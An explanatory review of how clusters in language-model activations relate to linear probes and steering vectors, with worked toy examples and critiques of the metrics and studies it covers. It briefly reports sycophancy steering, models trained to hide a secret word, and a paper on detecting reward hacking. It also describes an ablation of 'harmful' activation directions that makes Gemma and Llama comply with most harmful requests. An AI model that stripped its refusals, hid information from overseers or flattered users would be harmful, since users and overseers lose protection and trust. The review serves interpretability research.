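# Clusters in Language Model Activations as a Basis for Probes and Steering

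## Activations, clusters, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each of its layers, computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, treat each activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Points from similar text often lie near one another, and researchers hope to use this in two ways. They train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property such as truthfulness from an activation. They also change activations while the model runs, which is called steering, to change what it writes. Whether activations form groups is a separate question from whether those groups help with probing or steering. The word "cluster" also has several meanings, which makes it easy to mistake evidence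 about one question for evidence about another.

### One phrase on its way through a model

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran the phrase "Diagnostic services play an" through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers. This example treats each word as one token for simplicity. The model first looks up a stored vector for each word. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token position, and every layer adds its output to the stream. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At each position, it is a list of hundreds of numbers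 in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones.

Each layer makes two additions to the stream. One comes from the attention heads, parallel units that move information between token positions. The stream at "an" starts with information about only that word, and only attention heads can bring in information about "services" or "play". The other addition comes from the neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream at its own position and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in every layer. Six neurons, each in a different layer in the first half of the model, raise the probability that the word after "an" begins with a vowel. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at "an" into probabilities for the next word, and "essential" is the most likely at 0.75. When Shilov and colleagues set the six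 neurons to zero, the most likely word became "crucial" at 0.33, which is ungrammatical after "an".

This phrase produces 128 activations, one per layer and position, so a researcher has to choose which to collect. A common choice is one layer and one position, such as the last token, across many texts. The individual entries of an activation mean little. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that act on it, would not change the model's behavior. A rotation also doesn't change the distances between activations or their directions relative to one another, and the methods below rely on these.

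### Three things called clusters

A labelled class is a set of activations to which a researcher has given the same label. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) gave Llama 2 Chat multiple-choice questions with an answer letter already attached, recorded the activation at that letter, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The points always separated by letter, A from B, a pattern the researchers called letter clustering. Separation by the answer's meaning, such as whether it refused a request, appeared only about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, it appeared quite suddenly at layer 10. The same activations can therefore be grouped by both letter and meaning, and the grouping that appears in earlier layers may not be the one the researcher wanted.

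A discovered cluster is a set of activations that an algorithm grouped only by their positions in activation space, without labels. The LessWrong post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* applied such an algorithm to activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The resulting clusters included one of nouns and one of place names. Finer clusters separated "in" after a verb from "in" at the start of a sentence. The author named the clusters afterwards by looking at examples.

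A neuron group is a set of neurons or learned features that are active together or have similar effects on the output, like the six neurons behind "an". The learned features discussed here mostly come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, whereas an SAE feature is meant to represent only one (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

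Grouping activations is different from grouping neurons. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange their recordings as a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per text sample. Grouping the columns sorts texts, while grouping the rows sorts parts of the model. Their method does both at once. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) clusters SAE features and describes the results as "not clusters of examples".

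None of these groupings guarantees another. Suppose two kinds of text differ by 0.1 on each of 1,000 neurons. The distance between them is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2, which may be enough to separate the texts into two clear clusters even though no small group of neurons stands out. Conversely, six neurons can determine the next word while contributing almost nothing to the distance between two activations.

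Labelled classes and discovered clusters also differ in practice. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) compared clusters in five models with the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, using an agreement score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The score was between 0.08 and 0.31 just before a certain layer transition and substantially higher one layer later. A claim that clusters match labels therefore applies to a particular layer and needs checking there.

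### How k-means finds clusters

K-means is the most common clustering algorithm in this literature and one of the simplest. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, k, and k starting points called centroids. The algorithm then assigns every activation to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

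Imagine a model whose activations have only two entries, and four texts that end in a lettered answer, as in the experiment of Panickssery and colleagues:

| The answer | Letter | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| refuses | A | (1, 3) |
| refuses | B | (9, 3) |
| complies | A | (1, 1) |
| complies | B | (9, 1) |

The first entry depends on the letter and the second on the meaning. With k = 2, the algorithm can find different clusters in the same data if the centroids start in different places. If they start at the two refusals, (1, 3) and (9, 3), each compliant answer is nearest to the refusal that shares its letter, so the centroids move to (1, 2) and (9, 2). Nothing changes on the next pass, and the algorithm stops with one cluster per letter. If the centroids start instead at the two A answers, (1, 3) and (1, 1), they move to (5, 3) and (5, 1), and the algorithm stops with one cluster of refusals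 and one of compliant answers.

The usual remedy is to run k-means from several starting points and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance from activations to their centroids. That total is 4 for the letter clusters and 64 for the refusal clusters, so this method selects the letter clusters. A researcher who took them for "refusal" and "compliance" would mislabel about half of the texts.

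The choice of k matters just as much, because k-means returns k clusters whether or not the data contain that many. The LessWrong post started with 64 clusters and repeatedly split each one in two until it had 2,048. Some splits separated physical things from abstract ones, while others put the same word in both of the resulting clusters. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) clusters fingerprints made from gradients rather than activations. Its results varied little when k-means was repeated from four random seeds, but it used two clusters by default, and detection got worse where the data split three ways.

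### The linear probe

Training a probe requires labels. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version for image models. Given an activation h, the probe computes a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, w·h + b, for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and does not change the model. The training problem is convex, so any minimum it reaches is the best one available, regardless of the starting point.

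With two classes, a single sum is enough. In the toy example, w = (0, 1) and b = −2 give both refusals a score of +1 and both compliant answers a score of −1, regardless of their letter. A new activation at (6, 2.6) scores 0.6, so the probe classifies it as a refusal. The labels show which differences to ignore, so the probe finds the grouping that k-means missed.

A linear classifier in d dimensions can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points are in a degenerate arrangement. With activations 4,000 entries long and 500 examples, a probe can therefore fit its training data perfectly even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from an overfitted probe would be meaningless, and they considered error on separate validation data more meaningful. Testing a probe on new questions in the same format is fairly mild, and changing the topic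 or phrasing makes the test harder.

### The difference of means as a steering vector

The most common steering vector is the mean activation of one class minus the mean of the other. The two refusals average to (5, 3) and the two compliant answers to (5, 1), which gives v = (0, 2). The effect of the letter cancels out only because each class contains one A and one B. If the only refusal had ended in A and the only compliant answer in B, the difference would have been (1, 3) − (9, 1) = (−8, 2), which reflects the letter more than the refusal.

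Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A strength of 1 moves the compliant answer at (9, 1) to (9, 3), where the refusal with the same letter lies. A strength of 0.5 moves it halfway there, to (9, 2), and a strength of 3 moves it to (9, 7), far from every activation in the table.

In this example v points the same way as the probe's weights, but in general the two directions can differ considerably. A trained probe tends to give less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within each class, while the difference of means does not depend on that variation.

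Contrastive activation addition (CAA), developed by Panickssery and colleagues, applies this method to real models. It uses pairs of prompts that contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter. For each pair, it subtracts one prompt's activation at the answer letter from the other's, then averages the differences over all pairs. During generation, it adds a chosen multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream of one layer at every position after the user's prompt.

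Steering could have a large effect on the 50 held-out questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction or change was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. But for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, the corresponding probability was 0.63 without steering and fell slightly with steering in either direction, to 0.60 and 0.56. The team used held-out questions to find the best layer, so the reported effects may be slightly overstated, though the best layers were much the same for every behaviour. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form text worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers.

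### From reading to causing

When two classes of activations are well separated, meaning far apart relative to their spread, a researcher might conclude that a probe will predict the label on new data. The researcher might also conclude that an intervention built from the classes, such as adding v, will change the model's behaviour. Some methods rely even more on this second conclusion because they pick a different vector for each cluster.

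Fresh labelled examples are enough to test the conclusion about probes, but not the one about behaviour. Let u be the direction in which the later layers are sensitive, so that their score for refusing rises by roughly u·d when an activation moves by a small amount d. Adding αv then changes the score by about α(u·v). If u is (0, 1), the change is 2α. If u is (1, 0), the change is zero because the later layers respond only to the letter. The four activations and the probe's perfect accuracy are the same in both cases. No measurement on the activations alone can distinguish the two models, because u depends on the rest of the network. For the same reason, two classes that overlap badly may still yield a vector that works, provided that the difference between their means points along u.

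Checking a steered activation with the probe does not help either. Adding v to (9, 1) raises the probe's score from −1 to +1 by arithmetic, regardless of what the model then writes. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, and changing a thermometer's reading does not change the temperature of the room. They also found that random, untrained layers cut a probe's error in recognising handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. The probe could decode information that the network had not been trained to use, which illustrates Zhang and colleagues' general point that "decodability is not causality".

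In a causal test, the researcher changes something inside the model and measures the output. Ablation sets a component to zero or to its average value, as with the six neurons behind "an". Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case where a model completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle". Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" sharply lowers the probability of "Seattle". The researcher then restores the original activations one at a time, and those that bring "Seattle" back carry the information needed for the answer.

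Steering is an intervention, so a steering trial can test causation if it scores the model's output. It also needs a control. Shilov and colleagues zeroed six randomly selected neurons for comparison, and most predictions barely changed. For a steering vector, the natural control is a random vector of the same length, since adding almost any vector will change the output if it is large enough.

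## How clustering and separation are measured

Different measures of how well two groups of activations separate can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. Some depend on the distances between activations in the whole space. Others depend only on where the groups lie along one line, or on whether a flat boundary can divide them.

### Silhouette score

The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987, compares an activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. For an activation x, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group. Let b be its average distance to the members of another group, choosing whichever group makes this average smallest. Then

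s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the whole grouping is the average of s over all activations. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that a typical activation is about as far from its own group as from the next one. A common rule of thumb treats averages above 0.7 as strong and those just above 0.25 as weak, but high scores become harder to reach as the number of dimensions grows.

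The groups can come from an algorithm or from labels, so one set of activations can have several silhouette scores. *LASA* (2026), a paper on model safety across languages, computes two at every layer, one with activations grouped by language and one by meaning. For the four toy answers from the previous section, grouping by letter gives every answer a = 2 and b ≈ 8.1, for a score of 0.75. Grouping by refusal and compliance gives a = 8 and b ≈ 5.1, for a score of −0.36. The second score is low because the silhouette uses total distance, and most of the distance in this data comes from the letter. A linear probe can still separate refusals from compliant answers, and it classifies all four correctly.

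Some researchers therefore reduce the number of dimensions first. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) reduces the activations of speech models to 36 dimensions before computing silhouettes for Dutch speech sounds. One version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance. Another uses linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the labels to find directions that separate the sounds well. LDA would exaggerate the separation of any grouping in the data used to fit it, so the study fits the reduction on some speakers and computes the silhouettes on others.

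### Signal-to-noise ratio and d′

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the distance between two class means with the spread inside the classes. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define it as

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

where μ is the difference of means and each Tr Σ is the sum of one class's variances over all dimensions. The ratio takes no account of where the variance lies. In the toy data, the refusal and compliance means are 2 apart, and the letter gives each class a variance of 16, so the ratio is 4/32, or 0.125. The letter lowers it just as much as noise in the refusal direction would.

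*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tracked a similar ratio through the layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The ratio was the distance between the mean activations for true and false answers from four datasets, divided by the spread within each group. It rose through the early layers and levelled off in the middle to late layers, at about the depth where probes did best.

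The discriminability index, d′, uses only the line that joins the two means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, projects every activation onto this line, which gives one number per activation, and then computes

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(v⁺ + v⁻))

from the means m and variances v of the projected classes. If both classes are normally distributed along the line with equal variance, a cutoff halfway between their means has accuracy Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 2 therefore corresponds to 84% accuracy. In the toy data, d′ for refusal is infinite because the answers do not vary at all along the line, even though the signal-to-noise ratio is only 0.125.

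A linear classifier can still separate two classes well when d′ is low. Suppose two classes form long, thin ellipses tilted at 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5 along their length and 0.1 across it, and one lies 2 units to the right of the other. On the line joining the means, d′ is about 0.57, and the best cutoff classifies only 61% of points correctly. A boundary between the ellipses, parallel to both, classifies practically all of them correctly. Braun's thesis illustrates this and uses LDA and logistic regression to look for such boundaries.

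### Agreement between pairs

Steering datasets often come in pairs, so researchers can also check whether the individual pairs agree on a direction. For each pair they subtract the negative activation from the positive one, take the cosine of the angle between that difference and the steering vector, and average over the pairs:

mean cosine = (1/n) Σ cos(μ, xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻)

A value of 1 means that every difference points in exactly the same direction as the steering vector, while 0 means that on average the differences do not tend to point in that direction. The length of a difference has no effect, so a pair whose activations barely differ counts as much as one whose activations are far apart.

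The mean cosine depends on how the answers are paired, as Braun points out, but the steering vector does not. Pairing the toy answers that share a letter gives two differences of (0, 2) and a mean cosine of 1. Pairing each refusal with the compliant answer that has the other letter gives differences of (−8, 2) and (8, 2). Their average is still (0, 2), but the mean cosine falls to 0.24. Contrastive activation addition always pairs answers with different letters, as in the second case.

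### Held-out probe accuracy

Probe accuracy on examples outside the training set is the most direct measure of linear separability. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one linear probe on each attention head of Llama 2 7B to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers. Most heads scored near 50%, which is chance, while a smaller group around the middle layers did much better. Training and validation scores agreed closely. Each head in this model produces only 128 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream, so its probe is less able to overfit the training set.

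Once two classes are well separated, accuracy barely changes as the gap between them widens. For two normally distributed classes, raising d′ from 6 to 12 only moves accuracy from 99.9% to 100%. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes this problem in image models. After probe accuracy levels off, it is about the same for all the remaining layers, but a score for how well clusters match the true classes still differs between them.

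Many studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the cutoff score for calling an example positive. On simple true and false statements, Aiersilan's linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 93%, so it ranked the statements almost perfectly but its cutoff was in the wrong place.

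### Manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension

Manifold capacity is based on how many dimensions two classes need to remain separable. Bhattarai and Alhanai compute it as 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions for which random projections of the two classes are linearly separable with high probability, so classes that need fewer dimensions have a higher capacity. Because the projections are random, capacity can be low even when one particular direction separates the classes perfectly.

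Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which a set of points varies, which may be far below the number of entries in an activation. The Two-NN method estimates it from the ratio of each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In many dimensions, the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. Bhattarai and Alhanai apply the method to the pair differences. Shifting one whole class relative to the other adds the same vector to every difference and leaves the distances between the differences unchanged, so the estimate measures the shape of the variation but not how far apart the class means are.

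### The same accuracy with and without visible clusters

If two normally distributed classes in 4,096 dimensions each have a variance of 1 in every dimension, and their means are 6 apart, the best linear classifier puts its boundary halfway between the means. The boundary is then 3 standard deviations from each mean, and the classifier classifies about 99.9% of points correctly.

Activations from different classes are barely farther apart than activations from the same class. Two activations from the same class differ by random noise with a variance of 2 in each dimension, so they are typically √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5 apart. For activations from different classes, the gap of 6 between the class means adds 36 to the squared distance, giving √(8,192 + 36) ≈ 90.7. The silhouette is therefore about 0.2/90.7, or 0.002, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 36/8,192, or 0.004.

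If the noise occupies only 10 dimensions, including the line joining the means, the spread along this line stays the same, and so does the accuracy. (Without noise along this line, the classifier would be perfect.) But the typical distances become √20 ≈ 4.5 within a class and √56 ≈ 7.5 between classes.

| Measure | Noise in 4,096 dimensions | Noise in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% |
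| d′ | 6 | 6 |
| Silhouette | 0.002 | 0.40 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.004 | 1.8 |
| Mean cosine, pairs drawn at random | 0.07 | about 0.8 |

Classes can be linearly separable without forming visible clusters. Linear separability requires only one good direction, whereas visible clusters require the gap between classes to be large compared with the noise in all directions combined. A probe may therefore work even when the silhouette score is near zero, and k-means may fail to find classes that a probe identifies accurately.

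Real activations probably lie between the two cases. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) finds that activations have a low intrinsic dimension in all 11 models it examines, so their noise does not spread evenly over thousands of dimensions.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme comparison, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. It divides false answers into two kinds. Some reflect a strong association with the subject, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Others reflect a weak association, such as naming a city for a person about whom the model has little information. To sort the answers, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The silhouette between correct answers and false answers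 with weak associations was 0.33 to 0.40, and probes distinguished them with an AUROC of about 0.93. For false answers with strong associations, the silhouettes were 0.0022 and −0.0011, but the probes still reached AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63.

Probes therefore found some separation where the silhouette showed almost none, although an AUROC of 0.69 is far below that of the near-perfect classifier in the worked example. The two measures also rank the two kinds of false answer in the same order. The comparison is rough because the silhouettes and the probes may come from different layers.

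### Few points in many dimensions

High accuracy on the training data is weak evidence because, with few enough examples, a probe can fit even random labels. A linear score w·x + b in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers. Requiring a score of +1 or −1 at each of d + 1 points gives d + 1 linear equations, which have a solution for every choice of signs as long as the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). In two dimensions, a straight line can divide three such points in any way, but it may fail with four. For example, no straight line separates the toy answers (1, 3) and (9, 1) from (9, 3) and (1, 1), because the segment joining the first two points crosses the segment joining the other two.

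Braun's thesis applies LDA to 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun fitted LDA to 500 positive and 500 negative activations from Llama 2 7B Chat, then projected the same 1,000 activations onto the resulting direction. The classes did not overlap, even for a hard-to-steer behaviour whose classes overlapped heavily on the line joining their means. With 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary would almost certainly exist for random labels too. Braun notes that LDA is designed to find directions with less overlap, but the lack of overlap would be evidence about the behaviour only if it also appeared in activations that were not used to fit LDA.

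Measures without a trained classifier have a similar bias, because they use the class means, which are also fitted to the sample. Two samples of 250 activations each from the same normal distribution, with unit variance in each of 4,096 dimensions, will have means that differ by about √(8,192/250) ≈ 5.7 by chance. Computed on the same activations, d′ is then about 5.7, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/250, or 0.004, and the mean cosine for random pairs is 1/√250, or 0.06. These are close to the true values for the well-separated classes in the worked example, although the two samples here have no true difference.

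Braun computes separation measures on the same activations that produced the steering vector, as do Bhattarai and Alhanai, so their figures must include some of this bias. It is probably much smaller than in the calculation, because real activations vary mostly in fewer directions and paired prompts share nearly all their text, which cancels much of the noise in the difference of means. If the bias were as large as in the calculation, Braun could hardly have found such heavy overlap for some behaviours. The bias also matters less when comparing datasets of equal size, since it increases the measured separation of each by a similar amount.

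The first remedy is to use held-out data, for d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio as much as for probes. The held-out examples must also differ from the training examples. Aiersilan's simple statements come from 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, but the benchmark contains 200 true statements. Unless the wording varies, many must be repeats, and a random split will put copies of the same statement in both the training and test sets. Aiersilan also picks the best layer by its test score, which favours layers that score well by chance. This effect is probably small, since using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

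A second control repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels. The probe may still fit its training data perfectly, but its held-out accuracy should drop to about 50%. If it doesn't, the procedure leaks information or picks the best result from too many options. If the dataset contains repeated statements, the shuffle should give all copies of a statement the same new label. Otherwise the control won't detect a probe that memorises statements.

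The third control is to run the same probe on an untrained model with the same architecture and random weights. Even random layers preserve much of the information in the input, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. If the probe does equally well on the untrained model, its accuracy comes from the words in the prompt and not from anything the model has learned. Held-out data and shuffled labels would not reveal this, because the words do predict the label.

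### What PCA and t-SNE pictures can show

A PCA plot shows activations along the two directions in which they vary most. Because the projection is linear, any straight line that separates the classes in the plot corresponds to a flat boundary that separates them in the full space. PCA also doesn't use the labels, and with only two dimensions the classes are unlikely to separate by chance. Visible separation in a PCA plot is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference between the classes.

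The absence of separation is much weaker evidence. In the toy data, the letter has a variance of 16 and refusal a variance of 1. If the activations had a third entry for the length of the question, with a variance of 4, a two-dimensional PCA picture would show letter and length but not refusal, even though a probe could still classify refusal perfectly.

In their Llama 2 experiments, Panickssery and colleagues used PCA plots to judge whether a dataset would yield a good steering vector. The activations always separated by answer letter, even when they didn't separate by behaviour, so the team looked for the second kind of separation. For refusal, it was absent from the plot at layer 9 and clear at layer 10. The model may first represent refusal at layer 10, or the difference may already exist at layer 9 but only become large enough at layer 10 to appear in the top two principal components.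 The plots can't distinguish these explanations, but a probe tested on held-out layer 9 activations could.

The letters can also mislead a probe. If every refusal in a dataset had the letter A, a probe trained to find refusals could reach 100% accuracy on held-out questions at every layer just by detecting the letter. Testing the probe on questions in which the refusals have the letter B would expose the problem, but shuffling the labels would not. Training the same kind of probe on an untrained model would also expose it, because "A" and "B" have different starting vectors even when all the weights are random, so the probe could still score well.

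t-SNE, the other popular method for such pictures, is not linear. It converts distances into probabilities that two activations are neighbours, then arranges points on the page so that neighbours stay close together. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. Close neighbours in the picture are often close in the full space, but the sizes of the clumps and the gaps between them mean little, and a different perplexity or random start can change the layout. At low perplexity, even pure noise can form clumps.

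t-SNE can also hide classes that a probe separates easily. In the worked example with 4,096 noisy dimensions, an activation is closer to a random member of its own class than to a random member of the other class only about 56% of the time. A t-SNE picture would probably show the classes mixed together, even though the best linear classifier is 99.9% accurate.

Aiersilan presents t-SNE plots in which true and false answers form distinct clusters, and takes them as confirmation that the separation is "not an artifact of the linear classifier". The held-out scores are better evidence for this, because an artefact of training would not carry over to new examples, whereas the clusters in a t-SNE plot depend partly on its settings. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* omits such plots on the grounds that standard techniques "often distort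 high-dimensional geometry".

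## What unsupervised clustering finds in activations

Researchers clustered the activations of neural networks long before current language models existed. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in simple sentences. The network read one word at a time and kept a trace of earlier ones. Each of the 29 words was entered as an arbitrary code that shared nothing with the other codes. Elman averaged the activations for each word and clustered the averages. Nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones. Tony Plate warned that averaging could produce such groups without any learning, because words of the same category tend to follow similar words. Elman then clustered all roughly 27,000 individual activations, and none fell in another word's branch of the clustering tree. An untrained network might also keep the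 words separate, since each word always enters as the same code.

### Twenty-five million activations from Qwen2.5-7B

The Qwen2.5-7B experiment, which found clusters of nouns and place names, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its author ran 50,000 documents through the model and collected the layer 20 activation of every token from the second to the 512th, nearly 25 million in all. The author then subtracted the overall mean, scaled each activation to length 1, and fitted k-means to a random sample of 1 million, starting with 64 clusters and splitting them until there were 2,048. Finally, the author assigned each of the 25 million activations to the nearest centroid.

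To check whether the members of a cluster have something in common, the author showed a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 text snippets. One set came from the activations closest to a single centroid. The other was a decoy, with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. Over 500 trials, the judge picked out the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same test on 65,536 SAE features, it picked out the real feature about 79% of the time.

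The author points out that the two top-20 lists came from pools of very different sizes. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidate snippets, so its top 20 were the best 0.01%. Each SAE feature had only about 39 candidates, so its top 20 included about half of them, including weak examples that are often hard to interpret. Selection alone could therefore explain the gap between 97% and 79%. Using 2,048 clusters wouldn't remove the problem, because each cluster would still have about 5,000 candidates and its top 20 would be the best 0.4%. A fairer comparison would sample at random from each cluster and each feature.

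The test also covers only the middle of each cluster, and the 20 activations nearest to almost any point are likely to come from similar text. *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering*, a short post about a small model trained to add four-digit numbers, relies on this similarity between neighbours. It takes any example and identifies what its nearest neighbours share, such as a digit or a carry. The post has no measurements, but the procedure doesn't need the data to form clusters.

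The Qwen2.5-7B study also used patching to test whether centroids affect the model's output. It replaced the activation of the last prompt token with one that pointed towards a chosen centroid. Given a Java program that stopped at "import java", the unpatched model continued with Java's own libraries. When patched with the centroid of a cluster for "org" in import lines, it continued with libraries whose names start with "org". Patching in a centroid for full stops in the middle of a sentence made the model begin a new sentence.

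These interventions do change the model's output, but the evidence shown is only two examples. It includes no success rate across clusters and no comparison with a random direction or with a single ordinary activation from the same cluster. Replacing a whole activation is also a much cruder change than adding a steering vector, because it overwrites most of what the model had computed for that token.

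### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses an older method called leader clustering. The algorithm first computes a centre μ from a sample of activations and converts every activation a to

φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

so that only its direction from the centre matters. It then measures the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between pairs of activations in the sample, and sets a threshold at a percentile p that the researcher chooses. At p = 1, only about 1% of pairs are closer together than the threshold.

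After this calibration, the algorithm goes through a stream of activations. If an activation is within the threshold of any exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest exemplar. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a full batch, typically 16,384 activations, adds no new exemplars.

| | K-means | Exemplar Partitioning |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher chooses | number of clusters | distance threshold |
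| Each group's reference point | mean of its members, which moves | first activation in the group, which stays fixed |
| Passes through the data | many | one |
| Result depends on | starting centroids | order of the activations |

Rumbelow tried using moving means in the streaming version, but they often drifted towards the overall average and produced huge regions that contained most of the data. A mean may also lie where the model never produces an activation, whereas an exemplar always comes from a real prompt.

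Neither method is guaranteed to find the property a researcher cares about. With the four toy answers and ordinary distances, any threshold from 2 to just under 8 gives one region per letter, regardless of the order of the answers. Smaller thresholds give four regions and much larger ones give one, but no threshold puts the two refusals in a region of their own. Rumbelow found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B with prompts such as "40 (blue) red". A coarse threshold grouped the prompts by the final colour and a finer one grouped them by the pair of colours, but neither grouped them by the colour in brackets alone.

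Rumbelow tested concept detection on AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts and labelled texts for each. Rumbelow used the labels only to choose the best region for each concept, then scored that region on new texts. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the mean AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE features chosen in the same way and 0.946 for probes trained on the labels. Building the regions took about 3.6 million tokens, roughly 1,100 times fewer than training the SAE. However, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.931, so most of these concepts are easy to detect from vocabulary alone. The 0.937 came from using the mean of each region to detect concepts. The exemplars, which work better for building the regions, scored 0.832.

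A second benchmark, SAEBench, measured how much information the regions lose. Probes given only the share of a text's tokens in each of 203 regions were 78.6% accurate, compared with 95.9% for probes on the full activations. With 20,295 regions, they reached 90.5% of the full probes' accuracy. Such ratios somewhat overstate how much information the regions keep, because guessing is already 50% accurate on balanced classes. With 203 regions, the probes kept about 62% of the full probes' advantage over guessing.

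Rumbelow tested 21 models that had been trained to hide a secret word, looking for regions that the original model's activations never entered. For 17 of the models, at least one such region had the secret among its four closest vocabulary tokens. But Rumbelow had to know the secret to pick out that region, and an automatic rule found the secret in only 13 models.

The most relevant experiment for steering used 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts. At the best layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 99% and 100% of the harmful prompts fell in regions without any harmless ones, compared with 27% for a k-means baseline that used only words and word pairs. Rumbelow then replaced the part of each activation along the harmful regions' means with the harmless average. At layer 14, this made the models comply with 28 and 29 of 32 harmful requests, up from none. At the layers with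 the clearest separation, the same intervention produced compliance rates of only 22% and 16%. Among the four layers tested in each model, the one with the clearest clusters was therefore not the best place to intervene.

The regions depend on the order of the data, so Rumbelow rebuilt those of one Gemma layer with five different orders and matched them across builds. The best predictor of whether a region would reappear was log₁₀(nc²), where n is its number of members and c measures how closely they agree in direction. The means of matched regions had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 in the top fifth by this score and 0.59 to 0.62 in the bottom fifth. Many regions are therefore only roughly reproducible, but a researcher can use the score to identify the less reliable ones from a single build.

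### Clusters that form during training

Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, trained small models from scratch so they could follow the clusters as they formed. They invented 50 tasks, each pairing five input symbols with output symbols. An example consisted of an instruction, an input and the correct output. The instructions were strings of symbols generated from random patterns, and one task could have instructions from up to six very different patterns. Many tasks shared inputs, so the model had to use the instruction to identify the task. Wu and Varshney also made hard examples by changing one word of an instruction and assigning the result to a new task.

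They ran k-means on the activations at the input symbol and compared the clusters with the task labels, which the model never saw. In the main model, which had six layers, agreement rose gradually during training and was higher in later layers. By late training, the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement, exceeded 0.9 on a set that included the hard examples, so the clusters didn't just reflect similar-looking instructions. Agreement barely changed at layer 0, which contains only the vector for the input symbol.

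Accuracy on the tasks, by contrast, stayed near zero for the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose abruptly. Wu and Varshney suggest that the model first learns to identify tasks and then to solve them. Their best checkpoint came at epoch 51, close to the point where clustering levelled off. The timing fits their explanation, but they didn't disrupt the clusters to see whether performance fell.

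t-SNE was sometimes applied before k-means when it improved the clustering, which could exaggerate the separation between clusters. The share of a new example's nearest training examples that had the same task also rose sharply during training, and this measurement is less prone to that exaggeration.

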